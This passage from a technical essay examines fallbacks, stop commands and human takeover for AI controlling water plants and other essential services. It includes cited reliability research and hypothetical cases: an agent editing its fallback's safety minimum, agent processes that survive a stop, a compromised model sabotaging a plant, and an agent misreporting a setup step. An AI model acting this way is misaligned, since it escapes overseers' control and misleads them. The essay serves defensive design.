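An AI in a plant is a harder case because its fallback may have to run for weeks, and the AI will still have the same fault afterwards. Auto GCAS has to fly the aircraft for only a few seconds, and the pilot is usually competent again when taking back control.

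Learned controllers with a backup have no comparable record. The reservoir gate controller described earlier has a Simplex-like structure but can be slow to detect a wrong answer. Pandya and colleagues use trained AI for both the monitor and the fallback, so their approach lacks the verified part that a Simplex guarantee depends on, but it can cover tasks for which nobody has written a simple controller.

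### Taking the AI's control away

If an AI controls one valve through one cable, the switch can disconnect it. But an AI agent may have many routes to the equipment, and some of them keep working after the agent has stopped. *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, a November 2026 Water Online column by the management writer Gleb Tsipursky, makes this point using the example of Charlotte Water, a utility that involved its employees in writing a framework for AI use. Tsipursky wants the next test of that framework to be operational.

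Existing software for AI agents shows how a stop command can fall short. These products are mostly for office work and programming, but a utility could meet the same problems:

- When an administrator turns off an agent in software from ServiceNow, no new runs can start. The triggers that launch the agent have a separate setting.
- In a tool documented by Redis, a stopped agent first finishes its current round of work. The stop request expires after an hour, so an agent in the middle of a longer round could miss it entirely.
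- GoClaw's *Panic Stop* warns that its emergency phrases work only through messages, and not for jobs that a timer or another program has started. Nor can it recall a network request that the agent has already sent.

In a waterworks, the recovery path has to deal with everything the AI has left behind:

| What remains | How it can still move equipment | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Commands in a queue | The pump controller carries them out in turn | Hold the queue and review the AI's commands |
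| Scheduled tasks | A timer starts them without the AI | Disable every task the AI created |
| Other agents it started | They run separately, perhaps with their own logins | Stop them and block their access |
| Passwords, keys and open connections | Any program that has them can send commands | Cancel the keys and close the connections |
| Targets it has already set | Conventional controllers go on following them | Replace them with the fallback's own values |

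Finding all of this takes time, so the first step is to make the equipment reject commands from the AI and everything that acts for it. This is much easier if the AI has its own identity than if it shares an operator's login. Cancelling the AI's password alone may not be enough, because many systems check a password only when a connection opens and leave existing connections running.

Cancelling every waiting command can also be dangerous. Suppose the AI has scheduled a drain valve to open at 2:00 and close at 2:20. If the switch cancels the AI's remaining commands at 2:10, the valve stays open. The fallback must therefore be able to read the actual state of every valve and pump, and have a safe setting for each one that doesn't depend on the AI completing a sequence of commands.

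#### Avoiding a jolt

The fallback controller can cause problems if it takes over with the wrong internal state. A PID controller bases part of its output on the error it has accumulated over time. While the AI is in control, the PID controller may keep accumulating error that its output cannot correct.

Suppose an AI has held a tank's inlet valve at 60% for ten minutes, with the water 2 percentage points below its target. The idle controller's output is five times the error plus an accumulated term. That term began at 50 and has grown by 0.05 times the error every second, so it is now 110. The total is 120, so at transfer the valve jumps from 60% to fully open. A sudden change in flow can send a pressure wave through the pipes and damage them.

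The standard remedy, called *bumpless transfer*, is for the idle controller to keep adjusting its accumulated term so that its output matches the valve's real position. Here it would hold the term at 50, which makes its output 60, and the valve would move gradually from there. But if the AI has put the valve in a dangerous position, a smooth transfer starts from that position. In an emergency, the fallback may have to act abruptly, as Auto GCAS does when it rolls the aircraft and pulls up hard.

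#### Giving control back

In the earlier example of the town's water tank, recovery needed at least 400 cubic metres in store. Suppose a monitor takes control from the AI at that level and returns it at 401. An AI set to save energy will let the tank fall again, and control will pass back and forth all day, with a risk of error at every transfer. Engineers prevent this by returning control only when the tank is well above the level at which the AI lost it, say at 500 cubic metres, and only after the fallback has run for a minimum time.

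Separate levels for switching to the fallback and back to the AI are enough if the AI is working properly and only came too close to a limit. If the AI may be faulty or compromised, a normal reading shows only that the fallback is working, so the switch should stay locked until a named person has found the cause and approved the return. The AI also needs up-to-date readings, because the plant has changed while the fallback was in control. Before taking over again, it can make recommendations without controlling anything, as the ENEOS system did before it went into service.

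### Objections and how far the replies go

The most serious objection is that a monitor protects only against hazards that somebody thought of. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that when software has caused modern aircraft to crash, the fault has always been in the safety requirements, which usually missed a hazard, and never in the software's failure to meet them. The paper's example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software, which had much in common with a safety monitor, automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS caused two crashes, each after a single faulty sensor activated it.

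A monitor can catch a problem even if nobody foresaw its cause. A limit on the water level in a tank protects against a software bug, a hacked model or a bad forecast, but it does nothing about contaminated water. Auto GCAS has the same limitation, so Lockheed Martin and the US government had to develop a separate system to prevent collisions between aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby still favour independent guards around components that engineers can't verify. They found no mention of such guards in the AI companies' safety frameworks they examined, which relied on adjusting the model itself.

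The monitor's model of the plant may also be wrong, as the example of the wet road shows. Cautious assumptions help, and operators can check the model against the plant's measured behavior. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s² in routine stops, the formula should not use 5. Checking works less well for rare conditions, when operators have few measurements and are most likely to need the fallback. A monitor that shares data or sensors with the AI may also be wrong in the same way at the same time.

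Setting the switch to trigger more cautiously causes more unnecessary switches, which are harmful in an essential service. An attacker who can fake a sensor reading may also be able to force a switch at will. The nuisance budget is a partial solution. Before an AI goes into service, its designers can ask operators how early a switch may happen and how many unnecessary ones they would tolerate. If no setting is both safe and tolerable, the plant needs either a faster fallback or more physical margin, such as a larger tank.

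Many operations, such as the distillation column at Yokkaichi and the coagulant dosing at Hwaseong, have no simple controller that engineers could verify. But a fallback only has to reach a safe state and hold it for as long as necessary, even if it performs worse than the AI. A verified shutdown is enough for a column that can stand idle. A waterworks might be able to combine a cautious fixed dose with a lower flow, if tests on its own water show that this is safe.

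An AI that coordinates a whole network is much harder to replace with a simpler controller. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) would allow full automation for tasks where people are too slow, such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds, as long as the AI has preset limits and a fallback. For restoring service after a failure, it calls for a person to approve each action before the system carries it out. An operator can also confine the AI to conditions that an older controller can handle, an approach Boeing used on the 777, and accept the loss of performance. If no such controller exists and the service can't stop, people are the only fallback.

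## Keeping the fallback independent of the AI

A fallback is useless if whatever disabled the AI has disabled the fallback too. In the Navy's explanation, USS Thresher was lost to a common-cause failure of this kind, which began with a single leak. A fallback is *independent* of the AI when no single event can disable both. No plant can meet this definition for every event, because a large enough earthquake would destroy everything on the site. Designers therefore have to say which events they have checked, just as they list the disturbances that recovery must withstand.

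The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which Zio (2025) uses in lectures on risk analysis, is a standard example of common-cause failure. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The plant had several emergency cooling systems so that the loss of one would not matter, but their cables ran close together. One reactor lost all its emergency cooling, and operators kept its fuel under water with pumps meant for other jobs.

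### What the AI and its fallback may share

Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, splits the search for such events into two questions: why one item failed, and why the same cause reached the others. The answer to the second is usually something the items have in common, such as their design, software, location, procedures or staff. For an AI and its fallback, the list might look like this:

| What they share | An event that disables both | One way to separate them |
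|---|---|---|
| Power | The site loses its electricity supply | Give the fallback its own battery or generator |
| Network | A failed switch cuts off the AI and the operators' screens | Wire local controls directly to the equipment |
| Sensors | Dirt blocks the pipe that feeds both pressure gauges | Fit a second gauge with its own connection |
| Cloud provider | An outage takes down the AI and the control software | Run the fallback on site |
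| Identity system | Nobody can log in to stop the AI or start the fallback | Keep an emergency account that works offline |
| Maintenance staff | One technician miscalibrates both | Use different people, or at least different days |
| Training data | Both learned from records that contain no flood | Use fixed rules for the fallback |
| The model itself | The same flaw misreads the same situation | Use a different method altogether |

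The two failures can happen at different times. In Rausand's example, humidity in a room ruins a set of gas detectors one by one, perhaps over a long period. An idle fallback can fail this way months before anyone needs it, and only a test will reveal the fault.

One failure can also cause the next by passing on its load, as in the 2003 blackout across the northeastern United States and Canada. An AI could similarly overload its operators as it fails. If it sets off 200 alarms, the people who are supposed to take over will spend the first part of their available time reading them.

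### Outages that took the repair tools with them

On 4 October 2021, engineers at Facebook issued a maintenance command that accidentally disconnected the company's data centres from one another. A bug in a checking tool kept it from blocking the command. The servers that tell the rest of the internet how to find Facebook then went offline, because each was designed to do so if it lost contact with the data centres. That design is sensible when one server has a bad connection, but this time all of them lost contact and went offline.

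According to Facebook's own account, the outage also broke many of the internal tools engineers would have used to repair it. Remote access failed too, so the company had to send people to the data centres, where tight physical security slowed them down. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unavailable for about six hours.

On 8 July 2022, an error during an upgrade at the Canadian telecommunications company Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers. Its engineers managed the network through the same core network that had failed. Many of them also relied on Rogers for their own phones, and the company had to send out competitors' SIM cards so that staff could talk to each other.

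A battery fire on 26 September 2025 shut down a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea. Officials first said that 647 systems were out of service, then raised the number to 709 after recovering the software that tracked the centre's systems. The fire also destroyed a storage service that held about 858 terabytes of civil servants' files and had no backup elsewhere.

None of these outages involved an AI, but a plant controlled by one could easily fail in the same way. The instructions for manual operation may be on the server that has failed, and the phone list may be in a cloud account that nobody can open. Paper copies of both and a radio would solve much of this for little money.

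### Why write access matters

A fallback with its own power, networks and sensors is still not independent of the AI if the AI can change the settings the fallback relies on. In the earlier example, a town has to keep 400 cubic metres of water in its tank. That minimum might be a setting in a PLC that the AI agent running the pumps can edit. If the agent were told to save energy, it could lower the minimum to 300. If it then failed, the town could run out of water before the fallback restored the supply.

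If the AI can reconfigure the fallback, a single fault in the AI can disable both. The AI may need to read almost everything in the plant, but it should be able to write only its own commands, and those should pass through limits it can't change. Some plants enforce such rules with a one-way link, a device whose hardware can carry data out of a network but not back in.

Indirect routes are harder to close. The agent may have access to a password store or to the server that distributes software updates. Engineers may have used an AI to write the fallback's code, or tuned the fallback on records that the AI can alter. A busy engineer may also approve an agent's recommended change to the fallback without much thought. It helps to list every account that can modify the fallback and check which ones the AI could use, directly or through a person. It also helps to be able to isolate vital systems,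 as official guidance advises, as long as the AI can't undo the isolation.

### What a small overlap costs

Engineers often estimate the effect of sharing with the *beta-factor model*. It divides a component's failures into a fraction β (beta) that comes from causes it shares with its partner, and a remainder that strikes each component separately. If two channels each fail on a fraction p of demands, then approximately:

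> chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose the AI and its fallback each fail on 1% of demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together on 1 in 10,000 demands. If instead 5% of each system's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, those shared failures occur on 5 in 10,000 demands. The remaining failures coincide by chance on another 0.9 in 10,000, which brings the total to about 6 in 10,000, six times the rate for independent systems.

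| Share of failures in common (β) | Both fail, per 10,000 demands | Chance that the fallback fails once the AI has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 1% | 2.0 | 2% |
| 5% | 5.9 | 6% |
| 12% | 12.8 | 13% |
| 20% | 20.6 | 21% |

The last column shows how tests can mislead. If engineers test the fallback only while the AI is working properly, they may see it fail 1% of the time and never discover that it fails far more often when it is needed.

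Adding more channels of the same kind helps little. A third channel with the same 5% overlap reduces joint failures from 5.9 to 5.0 per 10,000, and a hundred more would not bring the figure below 5. NASA's *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* makes the general point that no amount of redundancy can reduce the risk below that of the common cause. But even with only two channels, cutting the overlap from 5% to 1% would reduce the figure to 2.

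An overlap of 5% may be optimistic. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. For safety equipment such as shutdown valves and gas detectors, they recommended assuming overlaps of 11% to 20%, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. The results varied widely between installations, and some had no shared failures in certain types of equipment, which suggests that good design and maintenance can do much to prevent them.

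These figures describe groups of similar components, such as valves of one type. An AI and a PID controller have little in common, and nobody appears to have published a beta factor for such a pair, which would be hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that both fail together on fewer than 6 in 10,000 demands, a plant would need about 5,000 demands without a joint failure. At ten demands a year, that would take 500 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence for software that lives depend on. Engineers have to argue for independence mostly from the design, by showing what the AI and the controller don't share.

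### Separate programmers, same mistakes

Software has no cables that can burn together, so it once seemed easier to make independent. In *N-version programming*, several teams write programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

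Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each program had to pass 200 tests before they accepted it. They then ran all 27 on the same million cases and checked the answers against a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed on the same two cases. Students at both universities had made the same mistakes, some of them in basic geometry. For example, to check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero and forgot that it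 could also be 180 degrees.

The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, objected along with several former students. They blamed loose development methods and inadequate testing, and said their own experiments had turned out differently. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those for which the critics had published failure rates. The experiment that supposedly contradicted theirs had counted faults in the code without testing whether failures coincided. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested 20 other programs for coincident failures and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

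Knight and Leveson studied one small problem, and they never claimed that multiple versions are useless. When three of their programs voted, the failure rate fell from about 700 per million cases to about 40. If the programs had failed independently, it would have fallen to about 1. Voting removed most of the failures, but a designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of about 40.

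### Do different AI models fail differently?

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The 48 programs that passed the entry tests failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the programs treated the circle that runs through three points as the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in code from several companies' agents. Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for three.

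A broader test gave a similar result. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, the gain was less than 30% of what independent failures would have allowed.

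Models also share errors when they answer questions directly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question with three wrong answers wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the overlap was larger between models from the same company, and it grew as models became more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure.

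*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models gave the right answer to 84% of the test questions, while the best single model got 90.5% right. For 98% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it.

A model from a different company may be less independent than it seems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that companies train on overlapping public data, sometimes build on the same base models, and evaluate with the same tests. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured the benefit of pairing models from different families. The correlation between their errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%,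 and it rose slightly with another method of reading the models' internal states. Each model's error rate mattered about as much as the similarity between the two models.

Comparing models in pairs can also understate the risk that they all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, while the forecast based on pairs of models was 2.1%. The result rests on only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, an operator who uses three AI models as successive fallbacks should not multiply their error rates to estimate the chance that all three fail.

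### An older model as the fallback

The *safe fallback* proposal would have regulators require AI companies to prepare weaker, more trustworthy models in advance, so that the companies could switch off a dangerous model without stopping the services that depend on it. Suppose OpenAI receives credible reports that the model guarding a company's network is helping to plan an attack. OpenAI would send the company's requests to an older model, using prompts that engineers had already adapted, and human security experts would watch more closely until the threat was over. The proposal's precedent is the requirement that hospitals have backup power.

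Whether an older model is independent enough depends on why the newer one has to go:

| Reason for removing the AI | Would an older model help? |
|---|---|
| Its server or network has failed | Only if the older model runs somewhere else |
| It makes silent errors | Partly, because the older model is likely to repeat some of them |
| The plant has drifted away from its training data | Probably not, if the older model's data are older still |
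| An attacker has compromised it | Only if the same attack doesn't work on the older model |
| It has taken unauthorised actions | Quite possibly, if the older model has less ability and less access |
| The supplier has withdrawn it | Only if the supplier keeps the older model running or the plant has its own copy |

For silent errors, Gorbett and colleagues use a standard formula that shows how the overlap works:

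> chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the newer model is wrong on 2% of decisions and the older one on 5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.1% of decisions. With a correlation of 0.3, which is within the range that Gorbett and colleagues measured, both are wrong on about 1%. The older model would therefore also be wrong in about half the cases where switching to it is meant to correct the newer model's error.

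A much older model might share fewer errors with the new one, since Kim and colleagues found that models of similar size share more errors. But it would also make more errors of its own. None of these experiments tested an older model as a stand-in for a newer one or involved running a plant.

The proposal is more convincing as a defence against an AI that misbehaves on purpose. Two models that get the same exam questions wrong may not both be willing or able to sabotage a waterworks, and a weak model may lack the skill to do it undetected. But the proposal leaves open whether a trick that works on the strong model would also work on the weak one. It also raises the question of what will happen after five years of progress, when a model old enough to trust may be too weak for the job.

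In a service that can't stop, an older model is a reasonable intermediate fallback if it runs on its own equipment and within fixed limits, but it shouldn't be the final one. It is more useful where nobody has written a simple controller, and engineers can test it beforehand on recorded cases where the newer model went wrong. For a task like chlorine dosing, an ordinary feedback controller has the great advantage that it was not trained on the data the two models share.

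A second model can also serve as an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs ran side by side, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. This works well when stopping is safe, but it doesn't help when both programs make the same mistake, because their agreement then looks like confirmation.

### When everyone needs a fallback at once

If many plants use the same AI model, withdrawing it sends them all to their fallbacks on the same day. This *correlated demand* can overwhelm fallbacks that would work well one at a time. Most plans don't account for it because they assume that one plant is in trouble while its neighbours are fine.

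Suppose 40 waterworks share a contractor with 5 relief crews, and each plant needs a crew for one random week a year. More than 5 plants will need a crew in the same week less than once a century, so the arrangement looks safe. But if the supplier withdraws the AI model that all 40 use, every plant needs a crew at once and 35 go without. Waymo's remote assistants also faced a surge of simultaneous demand during San Francisco's power cut.

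A company could withdraw its AI system because of a bankruptcy, a security flaw or a government order. In July 2026, members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would make AI companies restrict or switch off any system that threatened catastrophic harm. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that such a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it.

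Safe fallback at an AI company has the same weakness. A company with enough spare servers to run the older model for a tenth of its customers can handle a local failure but not a general one. To prepare for a general failure, it would have to keep far more hardware ready or decide in advance to serve hospitals and water companies before chatbots.

Utilities can reduce the risk by choosing different models from their neighbours, although the measurements above suggest that this protects better against a withdrawal than against shared errors. They can also count how many other utilities rely on the same contractor. A supplier withdrawing a model for commercial reasons might give a few months' notice or let plants keep a local copy, but neither is much use if the model has turned out to be dangerous.

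Returning to normal operation can also cause a surge. During Facebook's outage, power use at individual data centres dropped by tens of megawatts, and engineers worried that switching everything on together could damage electrical systems, so they restored services gradually. If forty waterworks restarted their pumps under AI control in the same minute, they could cause a similar surge on a local grid.

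### Can more backups make a system less safe?

In a 2004 paper, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three ways extra protection can backfire. He questioned the view, held by many experts after the attacks of 11 September 2001, that American nuclear sites needed more guards.

A part added for safety may itself cause a failure that disables everything. Farnam Street quotes Sagan as writing that independence in theory "is not necessarily independence in fact". In 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added to the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan as a safety measure came loose, blocked coolant flow and caused part of the fuel to melt. Similarly, an extra guard may turn out to be the attacker, and an AI monitoring agent with broad access to the plant could be hacked.

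Sagan also describes *social shirking*, in which people do less because they expect someone else to catch the problem. An operator may stop checking the AI's doses because a monitor is in place, while the engineer who maintains the monitor assumes the operator is still checking. The remaining danger is *overcompensation*, in which people offset the added safety by taking more risk. Managers who know the town has a fallback may let the AI run the water tank closer to its limit.

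The beta-factor model alone doesn't support Sagan, since in that model an extra channel can never do harm. But the model leaves out the equipment that connects the channel. In the earlier example, a third channel reduced joint failures from 5.9 to 5.0 per 10,000 demands. If its wiring and switches add one chance in 10,000 of disabling everything, the total rises to 6.0, which is slightly worse than having no third channel.

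Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a simplified security force as it added guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode failure. They show that his argument is coherent, but they depend on the simulation's assumptions and don't measure how often real organisations have the problem.

Sagan's argument is part of a longer dispute over whether organisations can run dangerous technology safely. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) compares two schools. Sagan's school expects accidents in complex systems whatever people do. The other studies organisations with excellent safety records and credits their habits, including the use of backups. Dulac and colleagues doubt that the second school's conclusions apply to complex, high-risk systems, and want engineers to analyse the system as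 a whole.

Aviation is the strongest evidence against a general rule that backups do harm. Airliners depend on redundancy in nearly every critical system and are extremely safe. In 1989, however, an engine broke apart on United Airlines Flight 232 and disabled all three hydraulic systems, which the aviation community had considered impossible. The crew had no training for this and steered with the two remaining engines. They reached an airport, and most of the people aboard survived the crash landing, but 112 died.

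Designers can judge a proposed backup by which causes of failure it shares with the AI. A second AI model in the same data centre shares most of them, while a handwheel on the valve shares almost none, as long as somebody on the shift can reach it and knows which way to turn it.

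## Whether human operators can take over

Many plans for an AI failure end with a person. K-water's slides on the Hwaseong plant, for instance, have duty operators step in when necessary. The usual argument is that a trained operator is on duty, so the operation can recover. It holds only if seven other things are true:

1. The operator notices that the AI is failing.
2. The operator understands what is wrong and what state the plant is in.
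3. Enough time remains to act.
4. The manual controls work without the AI and without anything that failed along with it.
5. The operator still has the skill to use them.
6. The operator has the authority to take over and is willing to use it.
7. There are enough operators to do the work the AI was doing.

If each of these seven conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all seven hold less than half the time. Even at 99% each, about one takeover in 15 fails. These figures are only a rough guide because the conditions are linked in practice. A tired and short-handed shift, for example, is probably weak on several of them.

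### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned most of these assumptions in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. Her main irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator may be. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which often includes emergencies. Automation also removes the routine work that would have prepared the operator to handle them.

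Bainbridge notes that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may control the process like a beginner. After taking over, this operator can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction. A process that needs a takeover probably also needs unusual actions, which take more skill than normal operation.

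Knowledge of the process fades too, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice because people acquire this knowledge by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The operators at Yokkaichi are probably in the same position now.

In her paper, she argues from earlier studies and plant experience and reports no experiment of her own. Later researchers have tested parts of her argument.

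### Noticing and understanding the failure

Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without paying attention to them.

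Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a pipe develops a slow leak and the AI runs the pump harder to hold the pressure. The pressure reading stays normal until the pump reaches its limit, and the operator then has to deal with a large leak and no spare pumping capacity. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to watch for unusual changes of this kind and to fail obviously.

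Even an attentive operator can't check every decision of a computer that works faster and considers more variables than a person can, and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, that judgement is a weak check on it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats Bainbridge's related point that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for.

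Much of the recent research on supervising AI concerns software agents, which pose the same difficulty. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its finished work, so they have to supervise it while it acts. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that this is hard when agents act at superhuman speed and several of them interact. Together, the papers suggest that neither kind of supervision is dependable for a fast agent.

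*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) includes a recorded programming session in which an AI agent made two errors, only the first of which produced a failure message. The agent looked for a file in the wrong place, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected code that contained the step. To a supervisor, that report would look like any other finding. A supervisor who saw the first error would have to decide whether to take over, check later claims more carefully or let the agent carry on.

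Some agents ask a person before they act, which helps only if the question comes in time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that asking after an irreversible action notifies the person but gives them no control over it.

### How long a takeover takes

Bainbridge reports that operators of manually run plants sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system has no such period and must act on very little information. The time the plant allows for a takeover has to cover getting a feel for the process as well as the physical work.

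*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers take over from automated driving systems. Drivers were faster when the situation was more urgent, when they had already been through another takeover in the same experiment, and when the warning was a sound or vibration instead of only a light or message. Holding a phone or doing another task that required looking away slowed them down. Age had no consistent effect.

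In studies where the average takeover was slower, the times also varied more. This matters because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash, as Martens and Zhang (2020) stress in their slides for *Transition from automated to manual driving*. For example, if the road allows 6 seconds and one driver in 50 needs 8, one takeover in 50 comes too late, even if the average is only 3 seconds. Martens and Zhang add that the 129 studies measured how fast drivers took over, not how well they drove afterwards.

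Drivers have little time to take over from automation, but they can easily understand the situation by looking at the road. The NASA psychologist Casner (2014) notes that pilots at high altitude have more time than drivers to deal with a problem, and more safety nets. Operators at many plants have even more time. But a waterworks operator may have to work out what an AI has done to the water over several hours, and cannot see most of it from the control room.

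### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its airspeed readings began to disagree, probably because ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was out of the cockpit and two copilots were at the controls. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the French investigators as saying that "inappropriate control inputs" then destabilised the flight path.

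The copilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The copilots were startled and never grasped that the aircraft was stalling, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012). The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people aboard died.

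Several of the seven conditions were met. There were two copilots, they had authority, and the flight controls still worked. But they did not understand the aircraft's state, and they lacked the skill for this job because nobody had trained them to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The fault was also a common cause, since the bad readings that disconnected the autopilot also deprived the pilots of an instrument they needed to replace it.

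The investigators described the disagreement between the readings as temporary. The takeover turned a passing sensor fault into a crash.

### Which skills fade

Pilots seem to retain the physical skills of flying better than the mental ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

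The pilots' manual control was largely intact. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot and other flying aids switched off, yet the group made few serious errors when flying without them. During the arrival, the pilots missed 15% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with 8% on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse at tasks that required them to keep track of the flight. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing.

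Casner and colleagues then introduced instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings for them. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters and strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. The last fault made every airspeed reading wrong, much as ice had done on Air France 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots had at most two stall warnings before they solved the problem, and the other half had between 4 and 13.

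About every two minutes during normal flying, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Pilots who stop following the flight when the computer is navigating may lose the habit of navigating themselves, though a correlation in 16 pilots can't prove that.

The study also had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it can't show that automation caused the weaknesses. But a 1971 experiment had found the same split in people who trained as pilots and then did not fly for four months. A plant that only checks whether its operators can still work the valves would test the ability that lasts longest.

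#### Endoscopists before and after AI

A study of Polish doctors comes closer to measuring the effect of AI itself. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 endoscopists at four centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. All the doctors were experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study measured the share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

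| Period | AI in use during the examination? | Examinations | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before the AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. A hospital that planned its fallback using results from before the AI would expect its doctors to achieve 28.4% without it, but they would achieve 22.4%. If the hospital compared only the two later rows, it would credit the AI with an improvement of about three points, although the rate with AI was no higher than the doctors had managed alone before the AI was introduced.

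Budzyń and colleagues list many good reasons for caution. They did not assign doctors or patients at random to the earlier and later periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, and the patients were somewhat different, although the fall in detection rates remained after adjustment for age and sex. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after a few unusually good months. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

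In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the medical AI researcher Venet Osmani warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, on a different colonoscopy study, interpreted the results as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from working with the AI. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk of uncertain size, and a plant can measure it only by testing its own operators without the AI.

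### Two takeovers that worked

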